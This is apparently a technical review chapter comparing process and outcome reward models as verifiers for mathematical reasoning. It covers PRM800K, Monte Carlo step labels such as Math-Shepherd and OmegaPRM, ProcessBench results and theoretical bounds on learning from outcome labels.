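The ORM could reach some of this agreement without checking steps. The first step of the solution above is correct, so a verifier that cannot predict the later mistake may reasonably predict success, which matches the step label but contradicts the outcome label. The last step is a better test because the verifier then has the whole solution, and the two labels differ only when faulty reasoning leads to a right answer. The ORM still agreed more with the step labels there, although probably few of the 162 solutions reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.

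The fall in trace error is stronger evidence. Majority voting returned a random solution from those that gave the winning answer, whereas weighted voting returned the one with the highest score. All of these solutions have the same final answer, so a verifier that judged only the answer would score them all the same. Yet the solutions the ORM scored highest contained far fewer mistakes. The ORM was clearly using more than the answer, though it may have relied partly on features that merely accompany good reasoning, such as tidy writing.

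Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, using newer verifiers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took solutions with a right answer but at least one wrong step and replaced everything before the final step with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and the larger ones' dropped more, so these verifiers had not just memorised which answer belonged to which question.

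The same experiments show that an ORM does not necessarily learn to imitate step labels. Before the replacement, the ORMs predicted the outcomes of these solutions better than the PRMs did. Since all the answers were right, the ORMs more often accepted solutions containing a mistake. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage because a model can correct a mistake later in its solution, and a PRM trained to treat everything after the first error as wrong will not give credit for the correction.

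Uesato and colleagues warned that their finding might be specific to the dataset. It may depend on how much the written steps help the verifier find the answer, and on how rarely incorrect steps lead to the right answer in these problems. If incorrect steps often led to the right answer, an ORM would learn to penalise them less.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The study also trained the generator by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each round samples solutions, keeps the good ones and fine-tunes the model on them. Yuan and colleagues later used a single round, while this study used several. In one version, the base model started with only five worked examples in its prompt and learned from any of its own solutions that reached the right answer. It never trained on the written solutions, so it needed only a few tokens of human-provided labels per problem instead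 of hundreds.

With majority voting, this model's final-answer error was 23.5%, close to the 22.3% of the model that had imitated written solutions, but its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the imitation model. Weighted voting with an ORM lowered its final-answer error to 16.6% and its trace error to 12.4%. When the ORM also selected which solutions the model learned from during training, final-answer error fell to 13.8% and trace error to 5.5%.

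The last of these improvements is less certain than it looks from the averages. If we count only the mistakes that both raters found, trace error was 2.1% when training rewarded final answers and 2.6% when it rewarded ORM scores. The apparent benefit comes entirely from solutions that only one rater faulted.

The results also don't establish that rewarding final answers made the reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues did not report the base model's trace error before this training, so we can't tell whether the 19.8% was an increase. When they applied the same reward to the fine-tuned generator, trace error under majority voting went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is well within the noise. When an ORM chose among that generator's solutions, trace error was only 3.7%. The model with the high trace error had never trained on human-written reasoning, and the lack of such examples may have mattered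 more than the reward.

Later work is similarly divided. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had mathematics graduate students check solutions to 146 competition problems by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards. Of the 117 correct answers, only 49.6% had sound reasoning, and none of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems did. Guo and colleagues blame the reward, but they did not check the same models before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training, counting a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, training on final-answer rewards improved the base models at every sample budget up to 1,024. Both findings can be true, since a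 reward may make sound reasoning more common while many correct answers still have unsound reasoning.

The best systems in the 2022 study started from the fine-tuned generator, and the two kinds of verifier again had nearly equal error rates. Training and selection with the ORM gave a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, while the PRM gave 12.9% and 3.8%.

### What the near-tie can and cannot show

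The PRM led by 0.7 points in the main comparison, or about nine test problems. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference, so the data are compatible with the PRM being anywhere from 2 points worse to 3 points better. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because both verifiers judged solutions to the same problems.

These particular labels are therefore unlikely to help much. But the experiment compared an ORM with the same ORM after a little extra training, so the two could be expected to perform alike. It does not show how well a verifier trained mainly on step labels would perform, or that step labels are no more useful than outcome labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues attributed the near-tie to the small amount of step supervision.

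The PRM's small lead may come from practice on hard problems rather than from the step labels, because the extra training used only problems on which the generator's majority vote was wrong. Training the ORM on the same 1,560 solutions with outcome labels would have separated the two effects. The quality of the step labels also matters. When Uesato and colleagues replaced the human judgements with an automatic rule that matched intermediate results, final-answer error was 15.9%, slightly worse than with the ordinary ORM.

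Neither verifier was consistently better in their smaller tests. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither had been trained on, the error was 65.4% with the ORM, 67.7% with the PRM and 67.6% with majority voting. The PRM looked better when the verifier chose each step in turn from 96 candidates instead of judging complete solutions. This change raised final-answer error by about 1 point with the PRM and 3 points with the ORM. The team describes these step-by-step results as preliminary.

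There is also a theoretical reason why a tie on short problems might not carry over to long ones. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps, provided the training data cover the relevant solutions well enough. The labelled GSM8K solutions averaged about six steps. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 36 for a six-step solution and 10,000 for a hundred-step one, so the theorem does not rule out a large difference on long problems.

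GSM8K is also unusually favourable to outcome labels because wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right integer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this with solutions by twelve open models, keeping only those on which at least three expert annotators agreed. The share of correct-answer solutions that contained a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). A positive outcome label is therefore almost always a fair label for the reasoning on GSM8K, whereas on Omni-MATH about half of the positive labels used to train an ORM would be attached to flawed solutions.

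Stronger models still reach right answers through faulty steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 physics solutions in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the right answer. Their standard was more lenient than Guo and colleagues', since a missing justification did not count as an error by itself. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of language models judged nemotron-3-super's solutions to mathematics problems from AIME 2026. The panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution with a right answer, including 0.17 fatal to the argument, compared with 4.86 defects, including 2.31 fatal ones, per solution with a wrong answer.

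## Eight hundred thousand human step labels on competition problems

The 2022 comparison of step and outcome labels on GSM8K ended in a near-tie, but only 1,560 solutions had step labels. A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems from MATH with about 800,000 step labels. This time the PRM did clearly better, solving 78.2% of the test problems compared with the ORM's 72.4% when each chose from 1,860 solutions per problem. The two verifiers differed in more than label type, so a second experiment with smaller models is better evidence of what step labels contribute.

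### What the labellers marked

The solutions came from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. The team trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and then briefly fine-tuned it to write one step per line. They kept this generator fixed throughout.

Labellers saw a problem, its correct final answer and a generated solution. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. They gave each step one of three labels:

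- **positive** if the step was correct, reasonable, easy to check and made progress towards the solution;
- **neutral** if it met the same standards but made no progress;
- **negative** in all other cases.

One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The generator set the numerator to x and reached 5x = 6x − 14, which is correct and useful. Rewriting this as 6x − 14 = 5x would be neutral, and concluding that x = 7 would be negative, because x is 14. A correct step that leaves out a long calculation also counts as negative, so the labels measure how easy the reasoning is to follow as well as whether it is true.

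Applicants first had to label 30 solutions whose errors researchers had already marked, and the team accepted only those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. During the project, the team kept mixing in solutions that researchers had marked and removed labellers whose work became too unreliable.

For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to simplify the comparison with outcome labels. Under it, both kinds of label show whether a solution contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first one. Labels on later steps would have given the PRM a further advantage. The rule also keeps the human work similar for both methods on problems without a checkable answer, since someone judging whether a solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway.

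The labellers produced almost 1.09 million labels. The team removed quality-control questions and steps that labellers could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. This dataset, PRM800K, has roughly 80 times as many labels as the 2022 study. MATH has only 7,500 training problems, so the team also trained on 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems and tested on the remaining 500, which later papers call MATH-500.

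### Choosing solutions that fool the verifier

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often went through many reasonable steps without making progress. For the rest of the project, labellers judged complete solutions, which the team selected in ten rounds. In each round, the team sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with its current best PRM, and gave labellers the highest-scoring solutions that had a wrong final answer. It then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

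Active learning means choosing the examples from which a model will learn most. If a solution with a wrong answer gets a high score, the PRM has scored at least one bad step too highly, so a person who finds that step corrects a known mistake. Under the cross-entropy loss, a wrong step with a score of 0.95 has a loss of about 3.0, nearly thirty times the loss for a wrong step with a score of 0.1, so labelling wrong steps that already score low changes the PRM very little.

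Because of this selection, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions were correct. The PRM still had plenty of positive examples, since a wrong solution usually begins with several good steps, and 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

### Results with up to 1,860 samples

To train the ORM, the team sampled 100 solutions per problem at random and labelled them by their final answers, which gave it over ten times as many training solutions as the PRM. Both verifiers started from GPT-4, and the team trained the ORM with the token-level method from the 2021 study. The PRM's score for a solution was the product of its step scores, with neutral steps counted as positive. Using the minimum step score instead, or counting neutral steps as negative, changed the PRM's accuracy by less than one point.

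With all 1,860 samples, Lightman and colleagues reported accuracies of 78.2% for the PRM, 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every sample count, and its lead grew with more samples. Newer models score above 98% on the same 500 problems, so these accuracies are of historical interest, but the comparison between verifiers is still informative for generators about as strong as the one they used.

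The gap between the PRM and the ORM is 29 problems, or 5.8 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both verifiers chose from the same solutions. The ORM's lead over majority voting is only 14 problems, about one standard error. The error bands on the published curves show how much the results vary between sets of sampled solutions, but don't include variation from the choice of test problems.

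Lightman and colleagues also divided the test problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM did better than the ORM in every group. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not. The ORM's decline was a mild form of the over-optimisation that the 2021 verifiers showed beyond 400 samples.

Extra samples helped most on the hardest problems, where correct solutions are rare. For example, the generator correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 in only about 0.1% of its attempts, or roughly two of the 1,860 samples, and the PRM gave one of those solutions the highest score. The PRM also accepted some wrong solutions. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question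 is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The correct answer is 1/3, but the PRM accepted a solution that gave 1/6 because it did not account for Bob having two balls of the colour Alice moved. The team selected both examples by hand.

Weighting a majority vote by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve on best-of-n. On GSM8K, weighted voting had been better than best-of-n, sometimes by a wide margin. The PRM's highest-scoring solutions were apparently reliable enough that voting had few errors left to correct.

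*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the study, described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". It said this method has a safety benefit because it trains the model to write reasoning that people endorse. In the experiments, however, only the verifier learned from the step labels, and the researchers did not use its scores to train the generator. Lightman and colleagues also argued that step labels have a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. The experiments support the performance claim, but they did not test whether a generator trained on step rewards would be safer.

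### Fresh exam questions

Discussions of MATH problems appear in many places online, and GPT-4 may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. The team therefore also tested both verifiers on exams published after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take in university-level subjects, and the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. Each method chose from 100 samples per question:

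| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM was best on every exam, so its advantage on MATH did not depend on problems the models had already seen. Its overall lead over the ORM was 9.1 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the scores as independent.

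The ORM's narrow lead over majority voting comes entirely from the competition problems. It did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, with about nine fewer correct answers across the 150 questions. The ORM was trained on competition mathematics, so it may have transferred poorly to other kinds of question, including physics and chemistry. The PRM was trained on the same subject but beat majority voting on the competition problems and all three exams, which suggests that it learned something more general about sound steps.

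A later test also supports PRM800K as training data. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs on ProcessBench, their set of labelled errors, and reported that existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. A PRM they fine-tuned on PRM800K did better.

### The same solutions with three kinds of label

In the GPT-4 experiment, the team trained the PRM on a small set of especially instructive solutions and the ORM on a much larger random sample. The ORM's labels were also less accurate, because some right answers came from faulty reasoning. The PRM's 5.8-point lead therefore combines the effects of step labels, active learning and cleaner labels. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would not have been a fair test either, because nearly all of them were wrong. Adding them to the ORM's random sample didn't improve the ORM.

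A fair comparison needs identical solutions with different labels, in amounts that would have been too expensive to collect from people. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM as a substitute for the labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a generator pretrained with about 200 times less compute than GPT-4, and trained small verifiers on these solutions with three kinds of label:

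- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step that it considered wrong;
- one outcome label per solution from the large PRM, positive only if it considered every step correct;
- one outcome label per solution from checking the final answer.

The large PRM tended to rate steps too favorably, so the team counted a step as wrong whenever the model gave the negative label a probability above 20%. They then evaluated each small verifier using best-of-500 selection.

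The verifiers trained on step labels were clearly the most accurate at every amount of training data. Those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and those trained on final-answer checking came last. The large PRM supplied the labels for the top two, so the gap between them measures the value of knowing where the mistake is. The gap between the two kinds of outcome label measures the harm from right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline because such answers may be unusually common in MATH, though they leave the choice to the reader. An ORM trained on MATH in the usual way would use final-answer labels and so have the larger disadvantage.

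These curves show how a verifier improves with more step labels, but the labels came from a model, and the study has no comparable curve for human labels. Human labels might give slower improvement, because a model's judgements may be more consistent than those of many different people and so easier for another language model to learn. On the other hand, any mistakes by the large PRM also went into the labels and could have limited how much the small verifiers improved.

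The comparison's horizontal axis counts labelled solutions, without accounting for how much more human step labels cost than final-answer checks. The curves therefore show that a solution with step labels improves the verifier more than one with an outcome label, but not which method gives the better verifier for a fixed budget.

### How much active learning saved

The team used the same small-scale setup to measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they selected from each 1,000, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether their answers were right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the steps in these solutions, and the team trained a new small PRM on those labels.

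Lightman and colleagues estimated the saving by fitting one line to the results with this selection and another to the results with random samples, then comparing the slopes. They concluded that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so 50 selected solutions per problem would do as much as about 130 random ones.

The calculation is harder to interpret than it sounds. Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy against the logarithm of the number of labelled solutions. Suppose accuracy with N random solutions per problem is a + b log N. If selection makes every solution worth 2.6 random ones, accuracy becomes

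$$a+b\log(2.6N)=a+b\log N+b\log 2.6$$

which is a parallel line with the same slope. If the two slopes differ, the saving itself changes with N, and no single factor describes it. The study does not give the slopes, so 2.6 is best treated as a rough average over the range that the team measured.

The saving also seemed to shrink at the top of that range, where accuracy with 200 selected solutions per problem was slightly below the trend. The team attributes this to having to include less useful solutions, since 200 is a fifth of the 1,000 available.

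The 2.6-fold estimate comes from a selector trained once, whereas the team retrained the selecting PRM after every round when collecting PRM800K, so the estimate doesn't directly describe that process. When the team tried repeated retraining in the small-scale setup, it was unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting verifiers were no better. Selection also requires generating and scoring a thousand solutions per problem, and picking out the wrong ones requires known answers. This extra work is small compared with labeling by people, but much less so compared with labeling by a model.

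### Why the earlier study found a near-tie

Lightman and colleagues attribute the GSM8K result to the amount of supervision. In their small-scale curves, a verifier trained on a few step-labeled solutions can match one trained on many outcome-labeled solutions. When the number of step-labeled solutions also grows, the PRM outperforms the outcome verifier. Uesato and colleagues had hundreds of times as many outcome-labeled solutions as step-labeled ones, so similar accuracy is roughly what one would expect from these curves.

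This explanation is plausible, but it extends the curves below their measured range. The GSM8K labels covered about 0.2 solutions per training problem, while the small-scale experiment started at 1. The GSM8K verifier had started as a copy of the ORM, so it also benefited from the outcome labels.

The two studies also used different problems. On GSM8K, a right answer almost always follows from right reasoning, so outcome labels are more reliable there than on MATH. This cannot be the whole explanation, because step labels still did better in the small-scale experiment when the large PRM had screened out solutions with faulty reasoning. But GSM8K solutions are also shorter and easier to judge, which leaves less for step labels to add. Testing this explanation would require many more step labels on GSM8K, which Lightman and colleagues did not collect. The advantage of step labels also appeared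 in their small-scale verifiers, so it does not require a model as large as GPT-4.

### The credit-assignment explanation

Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's advantage to credit assignment, which means working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. An ORM learns only that a solution failed and has to infer where the mistake is by comparing many examples. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains a mistake, so another negative label adds little information.

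A short calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a solution has ten steps and is correct with probability p, and that if it is wrong, the first mistake is equally likely to be in any step. An outcome label then carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, and the location of the first mistake adds (1 − p) log₂ 10 bits on average. When the generator solves half of its attempts, the outcome label carries 1 bit and the step labels 2.7. When it solves only 5%, the figures are 0.29 and 3.4 bits, so the step labels carry twelve times as much information. Real mistakes are not spread evenly over the steps, and some of this information may not help a verifier, so these ratios are upper limits for a simplified case.

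The small-scale experiment directly supports the credit-assignment explanation, because step labels beat outcome labels from the same judge on the same solutions. However, part of the PRM's advantage could come from how solutions were scored, since the PRM multiplied several step scores while the ORM used a single prediction at the end. The results by difficulty are less helpful. If credit assignment were the only cause, the PRM's advantage should be greatest on hard problems, but it was present at every level, including on problems the generator usually solved.

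### What the 2025 theory assumes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* challenges the idea that outcome labels are inherently much harder to learn from. It treats a solution τ as a sequence of H steps, where $s_h$ is the situation before step h and $a_h$ is the step taken. Each step earns a reward that the learner cannot see, and the outcome R is their sum. The learner picks the reward function whose totals fit the outcomes best:

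$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_{\tau}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R(\tau)\Big)^2$$

If the learned function matches enough totals, its partial sums must be nearly right. Errors could cancel in a single solution if the function overrated the first half by 0.2 and underrated the second half by 0.2. But if other solutions reach the same midpoint by a different route, the same second half will follow first halves with different errors, and the totals will no longer fit.

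With N outcome-labelled solutions, the paper proves that the error in the estimated average reward of a new generator is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions considered and δ is the accepted probability of failure. C measures coverage of the training data. It is the largest factor by which the new generator is more likely than the old one to reach any particular situation and take any particular step there. The proof relies on these assumptions:

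- a fixed generator produced all the training data in advance;
- the true reward function is among those considered;
- the outcome is the sum of the step rewards;
- C is not too large.

When they hold, the number of solutions needed for a given accuracy grows as H³C. Methods that learn from step rewards depend on C in the same way, so the paper concludes that learning from outcomes is harder by at most a factor polynomial in H. It suggests that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

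For mathematical text, coverage is the most doubtful assumption. The situation before a step includes everything written so far, so two different routes never lead to the same situation, and the argument about shared midpoints becomes much weaker. The paper acknowledges that for a language model, where each token extends the text, C becomes a ratio of probabilities for entire solutions. If a new generator is twice as likely as the old one to write each of ten particular steps, that ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it grows exponentially with length. The bound for step labels grows with it, so the two methods remain formally equivalent, but both guarantees become weak.

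Selecting among samples from the original generator is an easier case. Best-of-n can make any solution at most n times as likely, because the solution must appear among the n samples to be selected. C is therefore at most 1,860 in the GPT-4 experiment, however long the solutions are.

The assumption about sums also fits only partly. If we give the first wrong step a reward of −1 and every other step 0, the total is −1 for a flawed solution and 0 for a sound one. After rescaling, these totals match the outcome labels from the large PRM, but they don't match final-answer labels when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer.

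The theorem and the experiment are compatible. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, and for H = 11 the factor H³ is 1,331, so the theorem allows outcome labels to be hundreds of times less efficient. The ORMs in the experiment were also trained with a different algorithm, the token-level method, which does not fit step rewards that add up to the outcome. A better way of learning from outcomes might have reduced the PRM's lead, but neither paper tested this. The theorem does count against a stronger version of the credit-assignment argument, in which outcome labels always lack the information needed to judge steps.

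*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, shows that step feedback can nevertheless be essential. Chen and colleagues studied learners that collect new data as they go, and found the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent when a similar coverage condition holds. But they also constructed two-step problems in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers in a fairly simple way. With step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d². With outcomes alone, it grows exponentially in d, so doubling d roughly squares the number of attempts. They built these problems to be hard, and the proof does not show that competition mathematics resembles them. But it does show that outcome labels can require far more attempts than step labels even when solutions are short.

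## Replacing human step labels with automatic ones

A team of trained labellers annotated PRM800K, which covers one generator's solutions to 12,000 problems. Most later PRMs learned from automatic step labels, produced either by testing whether a language model could still reach the known answer from a given step or by asking a model to judge the step. These labels are cheap enough to produce by the million. PRMs trained on them were about as good at choosing among solutions as PRMs trained on human labels, but much worse at finding the first wrong step. This gap narrowed when researchers began to discard solutions on which two automatic methods disagreed.

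### Completing a solution from each step

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues defined a good step as one from which the correct answer can still be reached. To label a step, they gave a language model (the completer) the problem and the solution up to and including that step. The completer wrote N different endings, and a program compared their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ with the correct answer $a^*$. This gives a Monte Carlo step label, which comes in two versions:

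$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*]$$

Suppose the completer generates eight endings and three of them reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375. The hard label would also be 1 if only one ending had succeeded, or all eight. The soft label distinguishes these cases, but eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the true chance of success. If that chance is 0.375, the estimate has a standard error of 0.17, so labels from about 0.2 to 0.55 would be unsurprising.

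Wang, Li and colleagues sampled solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems from 7B and 13B models. They labelled about 440,000 solutions using a 7B completer, with N = 8 completions per step. At six steps per solution, this would take a lot of computing, roughly 21 million completions, but no human labellers.

On 160 GSM8K steps marked by hand, the hard labels from a 70B completer with four completions per step were right 86% of the time. Two older automatic methods, which compare each step with the steps of a reference solution, reached at most 76%. Larger completers gave better labels. A completer that had never trained on the problems gave markedly worse ones, so part of the accuracy depended on familiarity with the problems. The sample is also small, and accurate labels are easiest to get on GSM8K because wrong reasoning rarely reaches the right answer there.

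The resulting PRM did better than an ORM at choosing among 256 solutions. On MATH-500, its lead ranged from 1.7 to 4.1 points across three generators. With a 70B LLaMA 2 generator, majority voting scored 39.4%, the ORM 40.4% and the PRM 44.5%. These generators are now far behind current models. More surprisingly at the time, the automatic labels also gave better selection on MATH than PRM800K did. Wang, Li and colleagues suggested that this was because their dataset was four times as large and because PRM800K's labels are for GPT-4 solutions, which differ from those of the open models they were testing.

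### Finding the first error by halving

Completing a solution from every step is unnecessary if the aim is only to find the first mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which finds the first mistake by binary search. It starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and runs completions from the middle. If at least one reaches the correct answer, the first half is presumably sound and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the mistake is probably in the first half.

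Suppose an eight-step solution has its first mistake in step 7, and a binary search samples eight completions from each step it tests. A quarter of the completions from step 4 reach the correct answer, so the search moves on to steps 5 to 8. Half of those from step 6 reach it, which leaves steps 7 and 8. None from step 7 reaches it, so step 7 is the first error. The search takes 24 completions, compared with 56 for testing each of the first seven steps. In general, for M steps and k completions per tested step, binary search reduces the number of completions from an amount proportional to kM to one proportional to k log M.

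OmegaPRM also keeps the completions. Each one is a new solution that shares its opening with the old one, so the program stores them all in a tree. It can then search any solution that ended in a wrong answer for its first mistake. It gives priority to short wrong solutions that branch off from a point where most completions succeeded. PRM800K's selection of convincing wrong solutions is similar, because in both cases the generator went wrong where it should have been able to succeed.

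With the same amount of computing, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times the 200,000 produced by testing every step. Binary search explains only a small part of this increase. Luo and colleagues cut solutions into about 16 pieces, and halving 16 pieces takes four tests, roughly a fourfold saving. Most of the increase must come from reusing completions. Many of the labels therefore concern solutions with the same opening, so the amount of information grew by less than the number of labels. The team kept a random tenth of the labels for training.

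In the study's best-known result, the score of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of the gain came from sampling, because majority voting over the same 64 solutions scored 67.2%. Weighted voting with a PRM trained on the human-labeled PRM800K scored 67.6%, so OmegaPRM's advantage over human labels was 1.8 points, or nine problems. With the open model Gemma 2 27B, the advantage was 1 point.

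### What a Monte Carlo label measures

Human labellers judge whether a step is correct, whereas a Monte Carlo label records whether a particular completer reached the right answer from that step. The label can therefore be wrong in both directions. A correct step in a hard problem counts as wrong if the completer fails every time it continues from there. An incorrect step counts as correct if the completer fixes the mistake or reaches the right answer through a second mistake.

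The label therefore changes with the strength of the completer. Suppose a weak completer succeeds in 5% of attempts after a certain correct step and in 2% after a certain wrong one. With eight completions, the correct step gets a hard label of 0 with probability

$$(1-0.05)^8\approx 0.66$$

and the wrong step gets a 1 with probability 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15. Now suppose a strong completer succeeds in 50% of attempts after the same correct step and in 20% after the wrong one. It almost never rejects the correct step (0.4%), but it accepts the wrong step 83% of the time. A stronger completer removes one kind of error and adds the other.

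Running more completions has the same drawback. If a completer recovers from a mistake in one attempt out of ten, the wrong step gets a positive hard label 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and almost always with 64. In their hand-marked sample, Wang, Li and colleagues found that hard labels became less accurate as the number of completions rose above four. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as completions were added, because averaging more attempts reduces noise and no single lucky completion decides the label.

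A soft label estimates the chance of finishing correctly from a given point, which is also what the token-level verifiers of 2021 learned to predict. Those verifiers trained on one outcome per sampled solution, whereas a soft label averages eight outcomes. When the chance is 0.5, averaging lowers the variance of the training target from 0.25 to 0.03. A PRM trained on soft labels can therefore be seen as an outcome verifier with less noisy targets, even though its labels are attached to steps.

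Knowing the chance of success may well help someone choose which partial solution to continue, but someone checking whether an argument is sound needs to know whether each step is correct.

### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

ProcessBench, the set of labelled errors by Zheng and colleagues, tests the second ability directly. It has 3,400 solutions, half of them with a right final answer, and the PRM has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score combines the accuracy a on solutions that contain an error with the accuracy b on solutions that don't:

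$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. A PRM that finds 4% of the errors and accepts 95% of the sound solutions scores 7.7%.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most thorough comparison of labelling methods. The team trained 7B PRMs on four datasets. They tested how well each PRM chose among eight solutions per problem, generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, and how well it found errors on ProcessBench. For the model-judge labels, a general 72B model checked each solution step by step and stopped at the first error it found.

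| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, average accuracy | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

PRM800K, the smallest dataset, produced the best PRM on ProcessBench, by 10 points. The difference was greatest on hard problems. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels scored higher than the one trained on human labels on GSM8K (74.0% against 68.2%), but lower on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH (19.8% against 44.3%). PRM800K contains only MATH problems, so the benefit of its human labels extended to problems harder than the ones people had labeled.

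On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels located only 12% of the errors. It also accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the judge-trained PRM accepted 95%. These wrong rejections would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been labeled 0 because no completion succeeded.

Only the two middle rows use the same solutions, so they are the best evidence about the labels themselves. Replacing Monte Carlo labels with a judge's raised the ProcessBench score by 6.4 points. The human labels are for solutions to different problems, written by a different generator, so some of their advantage could come from those solutions or from how the OpenAI team selected them. The comparison also lacks PRMs trained on different amounts of each kind of label, which would be needed to compare how fast they improve with data.

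In best-of-8, the order is nearly reversed, with the larger Monte Carlo dataset first, but this result is much weaker. All four averages are within 1.6 points of each other, and none reaches the 66.2% that majority voting scored on the same solutions. About two thirds of the Monte Carlo dataset's one-point lead over PRM800K comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math.

### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-n evaluation checks only whether the chosen solution's final answer is right. Suppose that one of eight solutions reaches the right answer through a wrong step and the other seven have wrong answers. A PRM that detects the wrong step may choose one of the other seven and score worse than a PRM that misses it. In ProcessBench, more than half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems contain such a step, so detecting these errors can lower best-of-n scores on hard problems.

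Zhang and colleagues examined these solutions separately. A PRM they trained on the Math-Shepherd data located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Yet the two differed by only 0.6 points in best-of-8.

Some PRMs also judged solutions largely by their last step, which usually contains the answer. In four published PRMs, including the original Math-Shepherd model, the last step had the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. When a solution's score is the minimum or product of its step scores, the lowest step score largely determines it, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs. Developers who tune a PRM for best-of-n have no reason to notice this, because relying on the last step improves best-of-n results.

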